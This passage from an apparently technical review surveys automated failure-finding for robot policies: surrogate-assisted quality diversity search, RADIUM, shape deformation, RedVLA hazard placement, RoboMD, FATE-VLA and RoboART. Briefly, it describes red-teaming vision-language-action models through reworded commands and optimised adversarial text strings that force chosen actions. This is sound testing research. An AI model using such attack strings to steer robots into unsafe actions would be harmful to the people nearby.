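The method has two loops. In the inner loop, a quality diversity search fills a temporary archive using only the surrogate's predictions, which take very little time to compute for each scenario. In the outer loop, the program picks scenarios from that archive, runs them in the real simulator and stores them in a permanent archive according to their true results. It also adds those results to the surrogate's training data, retrains the surrogate and starts a new inner loop. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that some layout is disastrous,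 the search will tend to choose that layout, and the simulator will provide data to correct the error.

The surrogate predicted the right cell for only about 2% to 4% of scenarios, and its average miss was between 6 and 11 cells. It was still useful because the scenarios it proposed were spread widely over the true archive. Its mistakes also cannot put false results into the permanent archive, since every scenario there has been run in the simulator.

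### Repairing invalid layouts

Many of the layouts that such a search proposes are impossible. Two packages may overlap, or one may hang in the air beside the table. Bhatt and colleagues repair each layout before simulating it, by finding the valid layout closest to the one proposed. If $(x'_i, y'_i)$ is the proposed position of package $i$ and $(x_i, y_i)$ its repaired position, the program minimises

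$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2 + (y_i - y'_i)^2$$

while keeping every package on the table and clear of the others.

The difficulty is that two packages can avoid overlapping in four ways, because the first can be to the left of the second, to the right of it, above it or below it. The program handles this with switches that can only be 0 or 1. The condition for "left", for example, is

$$x_i + a_i \le x_j - a_j + L(1 - z)$$

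where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are half the widths of the packages, $L$ is a very large number and $z$ is the switch. When $z$ is 1, the right edge of package $i$ must lie to the left of the left edge of package $j$. When $z$ is 0, the large number makes the condition true automatically. The program requires at least one of the four switches to be 1. Because it mixes these whole-number switches with ordinary coordinates, the method is called mixed-integer programming.

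For example, suppose two packages are each 10 centimetres wide and stand side by side with their centres 6 centimetres apart, so they overlap by 4 centimetres. Moving one package 4 centimetres away gives a sum of squared distances of $4^2 = 16$, but moving them apart by 2 centimetres each gives only $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, so the program moves both.

Repair alone would let the search drift off the table, since a package placed far outside comes back to the edge. Bhatt and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for repair from $f$. Without this penalty, none of their surrogate searches finished, because the search exploited the surrogate's errors at extreme positions until the computation broke down. Repaired layouts are physically possible but not necessarily ones that people would choose.

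### How much the surrogate helped

Bhatt and colleagues compared two versions of their method with three searches that had no surrogate. The first version, SAS, uses CMA-MAE in the inner loop. The second, DSAS, also uses gradients. Because the surrogate is a neural network, a program can calculate how its predictions change as each scenario parameter changes. DSAS makes new scenarios by moving along these gradients:

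$$x' = x + c_0 \nabla f + c_1 \nabla m_1 + c_2 \nabla m_2$$

It therefore searches over only three numbers, $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, instead of the nine parameters of the joystick task or the six of the package task.

The team ran the package task with two pairs of measures. One pair was the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong guess. The other was the length of the robot's path and the total time the person or the robot spent waiting. The table gives the average QD-score after 10,000 simulated runs. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the archives differ in size and the tasks have different time limits.

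| Search | Joystick | Packages: distance and wrong guess | Packages: path and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS (surrogate with gradients) | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| SAS (surrogate without gradients) | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

Both surrogate versions clearly beat MAP-Elites in the first two columns but did not differ significantly from it in the third. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the third result to the choice of measures. Shifting the packages slightly at random already produces many different path lengths, so MAP-Elites could fill much of that archive without a surrogate.

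Gradients did not consistently help either. With the first pair of measures, DSAS did better than SAS on the joystick task and worse on the package task. The difference between them was not significant with the second pair. The researchers suggest that gradients help more when there are more parameters to search over. This fits the results, but it remains a guess because they tested only two tasks.

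The surrogate also takes time to train and use. On the package task, it saved enough simulation time to make up for this, but on the joystick task, the surrogate searches took longer than the simpler ones to reach the same score. A surrogate is therefore most useful when each simulation run is slow.

When the researchers also let the search change the simulated person's speed and rationality, CMA-MAE without a surrogate did as well as SAS with one, and better than DSAS. They attribute this to the two parameters changing a run much more than the positions of the packages do, which makes the outcome harder to predict. A surrogate may therefore be less helpful in tests that vary the simulated person's behaviour widely.

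### Four scenarios on a real arm

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the scenarios with a real robot arm to check that the simulator had not caused the failures. A user copied the simulated person's movements while a sensor tracked the user's hand.

In one scenario, the person has finished package 1, the robot has finished package 3, and the person now reaches for package 2. For each package the person might want, the robot picks the nearest other package that it still has to stamp. It picks package 2 if the person wants package 1 or 3, and package 1 if the person wants package 2. If the robot gives package 2 a probability of 40% and the others 30% each, its best single guess is correct. But the other two possibilities add up to 60% and both send it to package 2, so it heads mainly for the package the person is reaching for. By the time it recognises the mistake, it has to go all the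 way back to package 1.

The other three scenarios went wrong in different ways:

- The robot guessed correctly, but the layout brought its arm close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so it had to stop and plan a new path.
- The person and the robot worked smoothly until both needed the last package, and one had to wait.
- The robot was 90% sure of a wrong guess, but this hardly delayed the task.

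These recreations show that a real arm with a real sensor makes the same mistakes when a person moves in the same way. Because the user was following a script, they do not show whether people move that way on their own, or how often. The researchers also picked the four scenarios by hand, so the recreations cannot show what share of the archive would reproduce on the real robot. The team did not let people use the robot freely, partly because these failures are so rare that such a study would need a very large number of participants.

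Some failures found in simulation during development did not occur on the real robot. In several layouts, the simulated arm could not reach a package that the real arm could, because the file describing the robot's dimensions contained small errors, which the team corrected.

### Sampling failures and repairing the policy

Quality diversity search gets its variety from the measures. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, instead draw failures at random from a probability distribution that favours scenarios that are both likely and damaging:

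$$p_{\text{failure}}(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-[J^* - J(x)]_+}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ occurring in use, $J(x)$ is a cost that is high when the robot does badly (not the QD-score), and $J^*$ is the cost at which a run counts as a failure. The bracket measures how far the run fell short of failing and is zero if it failed, although RADIUM uses a smoothed version. A failing scenario therefore keeps its full original weight, and one that falls short by 2 keeps $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Among equally damaging failures, one that is four times as common in use will appear about four times as often in the sample. An archive instead keeps one scenario per cell, however rare that scenario is.

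RADIUM draws the sample by moving each scenario a short way along the gradient towards higher probability, adding random noise, and then accepting or rejecting the move. The noise helps to stop all the scenarios from collapsing onto one failure. The program also starts from ordinary scenarios and only gradually increases the weight on damage. RADIUM takes its gradients from the simulator itself, including the camera images, rather than from a surrogate as DSAS does. The team had to write its own simulator for this, and also provides a slower version of RADIUM that doesn't use gradients.

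RADIUM also tries to repair the policy it tests. After finding a set of failures, it samples new policies that stay close to the original but do better on those failures. It then searches for failures of the new policies and repeats the process. Without these new searches, a repaired policy could look safe only because it had been checked against the earlier policy's failures.

The team tested the original and repaired policies on a one-tenth-scale car that uses a depth camera to help it steer while overtaking. The original policy failed in 5 of 20 trials and the repaired one in 1 of 20. This fivefold improvement is based on six failures in total, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. The evidence from simulation is much stronger, since the failure rate fell from 4.4% to 0.6% over 1,000 trials. However, simulation seems to have understated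 the original policy's real failure rate. If that rate had been 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 trials would have occurred only about once in 700 tests.

RADIUM has two limits that matter particularly for robot arms. The proof that the gradient version converges quickly assumes that the cost changes smoothly with the scenario, and Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true when rigid objects touch. RADIUM also cannot find failures caused by things its simulator leaves out, such as a loose cable.

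### Who chooses the measures

RADIUM needs a good model of how likely each scenario is. Quality diversity search does not need one, but someone has to choose the measures, and the choice affects which failures it finds. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, used the robot's confidence in a wrong guess as a measure so that the archive would also include failures in which the robot had guessed correctly. That is how they found the layout that drove the arm towards its joint limits.

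A measure that nobody thought of is harder to deal with. In the joystick study, no measure recorded whether the bottles stood one behind the other, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis discovered that problem only by replaying stored scenarios. The archive could easily have hidden it, because MAP-Elites replaces a scenario only when it finds a higher-scoring one for the same cell. If two scenarios in a cell both reached the ten-second limit, one because the bottles were in line and the other because the user's hand strayed towards the wrong bottle, the archive would keep only the one found first. Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend working in rounds, in which the tester studies the first failures, chooses new measures based on them and searches again.

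Adding every plausible measure at the start is impractical because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measures. With 100 intervals per measure, two measures give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million. A tester can instead fix the number of cells and spread them out, but Nikolaidis points out that each cell then covers such a large region that new scenarios may all fall in the same one.

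A recent alternative takes the measures from the policy itself. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched over 25 parameters of a simulated scene, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the light. They recorded the activity in the policy's last hidden layer at the start of each run and compressed it to two numbers, which they used as the measures. Two scenes therefore count as different if they produce different initial activity in the policy. They report that vision-language-action models became more robust after further training on the models' own successful runs in these scenes, and that the models improved more than with scenes from random sampling or CMA-ES.

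This spares the designer the choice, but makes the archive harder to interpret. A designer can act on "the robot fails when the bottles are less than eight centimetres apart", but not on a range of values in a compressed hidden layer. And because those values come from the start of the run, two scenes that produce similar values at first will probably share a cell, even if the policy later fails in them for different reasons.

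The objective can also miss scenes where the policy almost always fails. Zhao and colleagues run the policy four times in each scene and use the share of failures as $f$, but they set $f$ to zero if all four runs fail. They do this because they need successful runs for training, and because one success proves that the task is still possible. But a policy that fails 90% of the time in a scene will fail all four runs about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$), and the search will then give that scene the same $f$ as one where the policy never failed.

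## Changing objects, scenes and instructions

Zhao and colleagues' scene search varied only 25 numbers. Many differences that a robot meets in use are harder to describe with a short list of numbers. A new screwdriver may have a thicker handle than the old one, and two people may word the same request differently. To search over such changes, a tester first needs to represent them in a form that a program can adjust without producing nonsense.

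### The shape of an object

A simulator stores an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. If a search could move every corner of every triangle separately, it would soon turn a bottle into a tangle of spikes. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the search move only a few corners, called handle points, while other corners, called anchor points, stay fixed. The rest of the surface follows smoothly. Without anchor points, the program could move the handle points simply by shifting the whole object sideways.

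To keep the surface smooth, the program gives each triangle a small matrix that describes how it should stretch and turn. Neighbouring triangles share corners, so they cannot usually all follow their matrices exactly. The program looks for the corner positions $V$ that come closest:

$$V^* = \arg\min_V \ \lVert LV - \nabla^{\top} A J \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert K_a V - T_a \rVert^2$$

Here $J$ contains the matrices of all the triangles, while $L$, $\nabla$ and $A$ are fixed quantities computed from the original mesh. The first term is small when each triangle deforms as its matrix specifies. The second is small when the anchor points, which $K_a$ picks out, stay at their positions $T_a$, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly they must stay there. The program then adjusts $J$ until the handle points reach the search's target positions. Pulling on one point of a bottle's neck therefore also moves the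 surrounding surface.

The tester can choose the handle points by hand or leave the choice to GPT-4o, a model that accepts both images and text. GPT-4o receives four views of the object with 25 numbered points and proposes groups of points to move. For a bowl, one proposal was to widen or narrow the rim. In response to a second prompt, GPT-4o ranks the groups by whether similar objects exist in the real world and by how well the change would test a grasping policy. It assesses realism only before the search starts, and no later step checks whether the finished bowl resembles a real one.

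Goel and colleagues tried an image model meant to keep deformed shapes realistic. On a USB plug, it badly distorted the connector, which the anchor points were supposed to protect, probably because its training images included few such plugs. It also took ten minutes per object instead of 22 seconds, so the team left it out.

The search closely resembles the cross-entropy method. It tests ten shapes per round for ten rounds, each time copying the shapes with the lowest success rates and changing about half of the handle points in each copy. It measures the success rate on each shape over simulated runs with different starting positions, from 64 runs for grasping to 4,096 for opening a drawer. A search takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

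The team tested four policies on three tasks. Contact-GraspNet uses depth camera images to propose a grasp, which counts as a success if the object stays in the gripper while the arm lifts and shakes it. Another policy opens drawers. The other two insert a plug into a socket; one receives the shape of the plug, while the other receives only positions and angles. The table shows the largest relative drop in performance that the search found, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

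| Task | Handle points chosen by GPT-4o | Handle points chosen by hand | With a limit on their average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Opening drawers | 62% | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug without observing its shape | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a plug while observing its shape | 78% | 72% | 43% |

The last column uses GPT-4o's handle points for grasping and hand-picked points for the other tasks. The results in this column show that the search does not depend on large deformations.

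These figures overstate the effect of shape somewhat, because each is the worst of about 100 noisy measurements. If a gripper had a true success rate of 50% on each of 100 shapes and attempted each shape 64 times, the lowest measured rate would be about 34%, which looks like a drop of nearly a third. The search also added less than it appears to in the table, since random deformations of GPT-4o's handle points already produced a drop of 65% in the grasping task, compared with 76% for the full search.

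The trials on real robots avoid this problem because the team chose the shapes first and then measured success on them in new trials. Goel and colleagues printed two altered plugs in plastic and tried each one 40 times. The policy that does not observe shape inserted the original plug in 90% of trials but the altered ones in only 22.5% and 55%, compared with 25% and 45% in simulation. In grasping, with 20 trials per object, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

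The team then trained the insertion policy further in simulation, making a separate version for each altered plug and training each on the original plug as well. On the real robot, success with the altered plugs rose from 22.5% to 90% and from 55% to 82.5%. This is good evidence that the earlier failures came from the policy and not from the plugs being inherently hard to insert. There is no such evidence for the bottle and the screwdriver, where a success rate of about a third shows that the task is possible but not that another policy would do better.

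One of the two retrained policies maintained its performance on the original plug, but the other's simulated success on it fell from 96% to 87.5%, although the paper describes performance as preserved. The team also tested each retrained policy only on shapes it had been trained on. A new search, like the one Dawson and colleagues ran after each repair, would show whether the policy had become more robust to altered plugs in general or only to these ones.

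### Hazards in the robot's path

An altered plug makes the robot fail at its task, but a robot can also complete its task and do damage on the way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, look for such cases by adding one hazardous object to an ordinary scene. They state the aim as a constrained optimisation:

$$\max_{s_0'} \ \mathbb{E}\big[J_C(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[J_R(\tau)\big] \ge \delta$$

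Here $s_0'$ is the starting scene with the added object, and $\tau$ is the run that follows. $J_C$ is the safety cost of the run, $J_R$ is the reward for doing the task, and $\delta$ is the least reward that counts as completing it. The search therefore maximizes damage in scenes where the robot could still complete the task.

Some of the violations involve a single event, such as gripping a knife or hitting a wine bottle. Others need repetition, such as knocking a bowl more than three times. The most complicated depend on the order of events, such as turning on a stove and then putting a book on it.

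A bottle placed at random on the table would usually be out of the robot's way, so annotators first run a stand-in policy in the ordinary scene and record the gripper's path. A program marks where the gripper travels, where it closes, and where it repeatedly moves up and down. An annotator then places the hazard in one of these regions (such as a bottle on the path, or a knife on the rim of the bowl the robot is about to pick up) and adjusts it until the stand-in policy causes the violation.

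Other policies take slightly different paths, so a program adapts the scene to the policy under test. It runs the policy and finds the point $x^*$ where the gripper came closest to the object. If the aim is to make the robot grasp the wrong thing, $x^*$ is instead the nearest place where the gripper closed. The program then moves the object from its position $p_k$ towards that point:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha_k \frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert}$$

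The fraction is a unit vector, so $\alpha_k$ is the distance moved, normally one centimetre. If the move would make objects overlap, the program halves the distance and tries again. The program stops at the first violation or after ten rounds. A bottle three centimetres outside the gripper's sweep is in the way after three one-centimetre moves, as long as the policy keeps to its path. If the policy steered around obstacles, it would be much harder to cause a violation this way.

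Zhang and colleagues built 135 such scenes from LIBERO tasks and tested six vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, VLA-Adapter-Pro, π0 and π0.5. The attack success rate ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5, and was near or above 90% for the other four models.

The paper concludes that more capable policies tend to be more vulnerable, but much of the gap comes from a few scenes where the violation depends on the order of events. OpenVLA did much better in these scenes, with rates between 23% and 28%, but did as badly as the others in most scenes with single-event violations. This is probably because it often fails before the danger arises. It completes only 54% of LIBERO's long tasks even without a hazard, and if it fails to turn on the stove, it cannot set fire to a book. The order-dependent scenes make up only 14 of the 135, but they fill four of the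 ten groups that the average weights equally. Counting every scene equally gives about 87% for OpenVLA and 96% for π0.5.

The rates also count a violation that occurs in any round of the search. When the team reran the finished scenes for π0.5 on that policy, a single run produced the violation 59% of the time, and at least one of five runs did 88% of the time. If every scene had a 59% chance per run, the second figure would be about 99%, so some scenes must produce the violation almost every time and others rarely.

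A high violation rate would mean little if the added object had only confused the policies into moving aimlessly, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the runs by what else the robot did. Averaged over the six models, the robot committed the violation and completed its task in 50% of runs. In another 35%, it committed the violation and touched at least one task-relevant object but did not finish the task. It committed the violation without touching any relevant object, which the team calls collapse, in only 3% of runs.

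This is good evidence that most of the damage happens during purposeful movement, particularly in the half of all runs where the robot finished its task. The 35% is less clear, because a single touch counts as an attempt. A policy that brushed against the right bowl and then strayed from the task would be counted with one that nearly succeeded.

### Whether the task stays feasible

Read literally, the constraint in RedVLA's objective requires the tested policy itself to complete the task. The team does not enforce this. Instead, annotators check that a collision-free path exists, so that a more careful robot could still succeed. In one group of scenes, none of the six models ever completed the task, because they went for the hazardous object instead of the right one. A separate reviewer also checks each scene, and the team keeps only those on which everyone agrees.

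In these checks, people verify that the task is feasible in the scene as the annotators left it. Once the program starts moving the object, it tests only whether the new scene is physically valid, for example that no objects overlap. Zhang and colleagues argue that the task must remain feasible because only the hazard has moved. That is plausible for a small bottle on a wide table, but ten one-centimetre moves can shift an object ten centimetres, enough to close a narrow gap.

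Some of the listed hazards also fit the requirement poorly. One type of scene moves the target object step by step out of the arm's reach, so that the robot strains to reach it. Another puts an obstacle where the robot should set something down. Some of the damage in these scenes may occur because no policy could complete the task safely, although a good policy would at least stop trying. Rerunning the finished scenes with a careful human operator or a motion planner would show whether the tasks can be completed safely.

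### Hazards on a real table, and a guard against them

The team also tried the idea on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. In an uncluttered scene, the robots successfully put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl more than 90% of the time. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the path of the arm. The robots picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of runs, with ten runs per task. This confirms that the weakness is not an artefact of the simulator. The experiment does not test the search, because the researchers appear to have placed the objects by hand.

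Zhang and colleagues used the unsafe runs to train a guard that stops the robot when a risk score rises above a threshold. At each step, a small recurrent network (one that keeps a memory of earlier steps) computes the score from 1,024 numbers inside π0. The data came from 400 unsafe and 400 safe runs, and half of the safe runs included a hazard that the robot had avoided. Without these avoided hazards, the guard could have learned to give a high score whenever a knife was in view.

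On the tasks it was trained on, the guard reduced the share of runs with a violation from 90.9% to 31.4%, while success in ordinary scenes fell by about 4 percentage points. On two held-out tasks, violations fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and success in ordinary scenes fell by 10 points. The held-out tasks came from the same LIBERO suite as the training tasks, so it remains unclear how well the guard would work in a different kitchen. Unlike the search, the guard also needs access to the policy's internals.

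### Predicting failure under new lighting and colours

RedVLA needs a new run each time it moves an object. In *ROBOMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) try to predict failures from earlier runs, including failures under untested changes.

They begin by running the policy under a limited set of changes, such as a red table or dimmer light, and recording an image, a short description and the result. A neural network then turns each image and description into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. Its training arranges the recorded runs by outcome, partly through this loss:

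$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j} \Big[ \mathbb{1}\{y_i = y_j\}\, d_{ij} + \mathbb{1}\{y_i \ne y_j\} \max(0,\ m - d_{ij}) \Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome of run $i$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of runs $i$ and $j$, and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, two failures 0.3 apart add 0.3 to the loss, so training pulls them together. A failure and a success 0.3 apart add 0.7, so training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 1.

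A reinforcement learning agent then explores this space. Each action is a point in it, and the program uses the nearest recorded run to decide whether that point counts as a failure. The agent receives a reward if that run failed and a penalty if it succeeded. Both shrink as the distance to the recorded run grows, and the agent also loses reward for choosing the same failure repeatedly. Exploration needs almost no resources because the robot doesn't have to move. After training, the program uses the agent's preferences as a map of where the robot's policy is likely to fail.

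The method can help predict how a policy will handle an untested black table only if the table's embedding lies near those of tables that cause similar problems. There is some evidence that the embedding space is orderly enough for this. When the team dimmed a red light in five steps, the embedding moved steadily away from its starting point as the policy went from failing to succeeding. However, this test covered only one kind of change and one policy, and embeddings may shift less predictably when colours or shapes change.

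Sagar and colleagues tested predictions for 21 unseen changes in each of four simulated tasks, and the accuracies were 61%, 68%, 74% and 80%. Guessing with even odds would get at least 13 of 21 right (about 62%) roughly one time in five, so the lowest result is weak evidence. The highest would be very unlikely by chance. On a real arm, the method correctly ranked four objects by how likely they were to cause failure, including a piece of bread that was not in its training data.

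In a separate test, RoboMD correctly identified which of two recorded situations had led to a failure in 81% of cases on average, compared with 54% for GPT-4o with five examples. The comparison favours RoboMD, because its training used many runs of the policy in question, but it does show that a general model cannot easily predict a particular policy's weaknesses from pictures.

RoboMD's predictions were useful for retraining on one simple task, lifting a cube. The policy improved from 68% to 93% after further training on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest, which used 1.3 gigabytes of data. Training on all the known failures used 9 gigabytes and gave only 85%.

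The agent's preferences are better read as a ranking than as probabilities, because its training rewards it for reaching failures but doesn't require it to choose changes in proportion to how often the robot fails under them. The paper also offers proofs that the embedding speeds up the search without changing the best strategy. The proofs treat the embedding as a bonus added to the reward, but the embedding is a list of 512 numbers and the reward is a single number, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

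### Spreading tests out and aiming them at failures

A tester who is willing to run every scene can use a simpler kind of prediction to decide which scene to run next, as *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) does. The robot's task is to pick up one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a sponge, from a 45 by 40 centimetre area in a simulator. The search chooses the object, its position and its orientation.

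It starts with adaptive random testing, an older method for spreading tests out. The program generates several random candidates and runs the one whose nearest earlier test is furthest away:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \ \min_{s \in S} \ \text{dist}(c, s)$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates and $S$ is the set of scenes already tested. Suppose earlier tests placed a carrot at 0 and 10 centimetres along a line, and the candidate positions are 2, 6 and 9 centimetres. Their distances to the nearest earlier test are 2, 4 and 1 centimetres, so the program picks 6.

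Once the tests include at least one success and one failure, the program trains a model to predict failure from the scene parameters, and retrains it after every run. Kanwal and colleagues propose two ways to use it. In one, the program goes through the candidates from the most to the least distant and runs the first that the model expects to fail. In the other, it generates candidates partly around earlier failures and gives each one a score:

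$$\text{score}(c) = \alpha\, p_{\text{fail}}(c) + (1-\alpha)\, d(c), \qquad \alpha = \min(0.85,\ i/N)$$

Here $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted chance of failure, $d$ is the distance to the nearest earlier test, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $i/N$ is the share of the budget already spent. Suppose one candidate has a predicted failure chance of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.9. Halfway through the budget, they score 0.5 and 0.6, so the program chooses the second, less familiar scene. After 80% of the budget, they score 0.68 and 0.42, so it chooses the first, which is more likely to cause a failure. The limit of 0.85 keeps some exploration until the end.

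The team tested OpenVLA, π0, EO-1 and GR00T-N1.6. GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell from 64.4% on scenes chosen by a baseline method to 34.7% on scenes chosen by the new one. The policy was the same, so the difference comes from the choice of scenes. In the same number of trials, a tester using the new method would find about 1.8 times as many failures. The team deliberately chose one of the easiest tasks in the simulator because failures are harder to find where policies do well.

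The paper also measures the variety of failures by the share of the table's surface on which they occurred. This prevents repeated failures in one corner from counting as variety. The measure is less useful for distinguishing causes, because a gripper that closes too early will fail in the same way all over the table. The distance measure can also mislead if a program combines positions in metres and angles in radians without rescaling them. A quarter turn then counts as 1.57, which is far more than any move across a table 45 centimetres wide.

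### The wording of instructions

A vision-language-action model also fails when it misunderstands its task. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early automatic search for such failures. A language model rewrites the robot's commands as a person might phrase them, and the tester looks for versions that make the robot fail. For example, "Put the carrot in the bowl" might become "could you pop that orange vegetable in the dish?"

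To be realistic, a rewritten command has to sound like something a person would say and mean the same as the original. If the language model changes the meaning, for example by writing "put the carrot by the bowl", a robot that does exactly that will appear to have failed. People can check the commands by reading them, which is easier than judging whether a deformed bottle is realistic.

Later work has gone in two directions. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites commands and, judging by its title, aims for more varied ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones, Robey and colleagues, 2025) instead optimises a string of text to make the robot perform a particular action. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this attack needs access to the policy's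 internals, while the two rewriting methods do not. Nobody would say such a string by accident, so the attack tests security against an attacker more than robustness to ordinary speech.

Zhang and colleagues also tried cruder changes to the commands. With the correct instruction and no added hazard, the policy completed 94% of its tasks. It still completed 47% with no instruction and 41% with an unrelated one. The policy evidently completes many tasks by recognising the scene and repeating what it did there in training. These results suggest a problem for any test of wording, since the policy can often succeed without using the instruction.

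A policy that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rephrases them. The tester would wrongly conclude that it understands "pop that orange vegetable in the dish", when it would have moved the carrot whatever the instruction. It is better to use a scene in which the robot could sensibly do either of two tasks, request each task in several wordings, and check that the robot's behaviour changes with the task requested.

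In ordinary scenes, the altered instructions led to safety violations only about 5% of the time. The paper cites this as evidence that the hazards cause the damage rather than the wording. But ordinary scenes contain no added knife or bottle, so even a badly confused robot has less to damage.

### What each search needs

None of these four searches needs the tested policy's weights, but they differ in what they observe and how many runs they use.

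| Search | What it changes | What it observes | Size of the search | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Shape of one object | Success over many runs | 100 shapes, with 64 to 4,096 runs each | Failures due to a slippery surface or a new opening |
| Zhang and colleagues | Position of one added hazard | Path of the gripper and any violation | Up to 10 rounds per scene | Hazards and violations that are not on its list |
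| Sagar and colleagues | Lighting, colours, sizes and objects | Images and results of recorded runs | No runs beyond the recorded ones | Failures unlike any in the recorded runs |
| Kanwal and colleagues | Choice, position and orientation of one object | Success or failure | One run per scene | Failures due to lighting, clutter or wording |

Both RedVLA and RoboMD require human work in addition to runs. RedVLA uses few runs per scene, but an annotator spends three to five minutes building and checking each scene, or about seven to eleven hours for all 135. RoboMD's search uses no new runs, but someone must first collect recorded runs and decide which changes to include. If the recordings come from a real robot, RoboMD can work without a simulator, which makes it the natural choice where simulation is poor, as with cloth or liquids.

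Most of these searches also change one kind of thing at a time, so they can miss failures that need a combination. A policy may manage a thick-handled screwdriver in good light and an ordinary one in dim light, but drop the thick one in dim light. The walking robot of Shi and colleagues was also vulnerable to combined disturbances. A joint search has many more cases to cover, since 100 shapes, 100 lighting conditions and 100 wordings make a million combinations. Sagar and colleagues partly address this with a simpler version of RoboMD that works from a known list of changes. Its agent adds changes one after another, such as a black table, then half the light, then a different table size, until the policy fails.

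## Testing on edited images and in learned video simulators

Most of the searches described so far run the policy in a physics simulator. If the policy works from camera images, the simulator must also look like the real scene, or the policy may fail only because the images look wrong. Setting up such a simulator for a new environment can take months, according to *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Real trials avoid that problem but are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs. Some real trials are also too dangerous, such as checking whether a robot stops when a person's hand is next to the block it is reaching for.

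Image and video generators can also create test scenes. A tester can photograph the real table, have a program add a person or change the lighting, and see how the policy responds. The simplest method examines only the edited photographs, while a more ambitious one generates a video of the whole run.

### Predicting failure from edited photographs

RoboART, a method by Majumdar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, estimates a policy's success rate under changed conditions without moving the robot. The tester lists changes the robot might meet, such as blue lighting or a laptop on the table, and the method gives an estimate for each. It needs only the policy, the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions and photographs from the start of ordinary runs.

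An image generator, Imagen 3, edits the photographs according to written instructions. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, compares them with the original and picks the best or rejects all four. The team gave the vision-language model a shortened instruction because the full one made it reject many acceptable edits.

The program then measures how unfamiliar each edited photograph is to the policy. It uses the policy's own embedding $\phi(o)$, which the network computes from an observation $o$ before choosing an action:

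$$s(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(o)} \left(1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right)$$

Here $N_k(o)$ is the set of $k$ training photographs with the closest embeddings. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so each term is 0 if they point in the same direction, 0.015 if they are 10 degrees apart and 0.23 if they are 40 degrees apart. A person behind the table changes many pixels but may barely change the embedding if the policy has learned to ignore the background. This embedding needs no recorded failures, unlike that of Sagar and colleagues, but the tester needs access to the policy's internals.

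A photograph counts as anomalous if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If $\alpha_f$ is the share of anomalous photographs under change $f$, the predicted success rate is

$$R_f \approx 1 - \alpha_f$$

The program chooses the threshold $\tau$ so that this rule holds in ordinary conditions. Suppose the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time and the tester has 100 ordinary photographs that were not used in training. Then $\tau$ is the 66th smallest of their scores, because $0.65 \times 101 = 65.65$, which rounds up to 66. Using 101 instead of 100 is a small correction from conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often new ordinary photographs will exceed the threshold. The predicted success rate is 10% if 90 of 100 photographs edited to show a different table height exceed $\tau$, and 64% if 36 of 100 photographs edited to add a person do.

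This calibration matches only the total number of anomalies to the total number of failures. The 34 ordinary photographs above the threshold may not be the ones in which the robot would fail. If the robot fails 35% of the time because its gripper is slippery, the program will still treat about 35% of ordinary photographs as anomalous. The method therefore assumes that failures increase with unfamiliarity at about the same rate as anomalies do, and only real trials can confirm this.

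### How accurate the predictions were

The team tested RoboART on two policies that had learned to grasp objects from over 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and pink table covering. One was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of arm movements. The other was a hybrid that could also choose a target position and let a motion planner take the arm there. Both succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials in ordinary conditions.

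The team ran each policy at least 20 times under each of twelve changes, for a total of over 500 real trials. The changes were three colours of light, three colours of table covering, four added objects, a person standing close to the table and a different table height.

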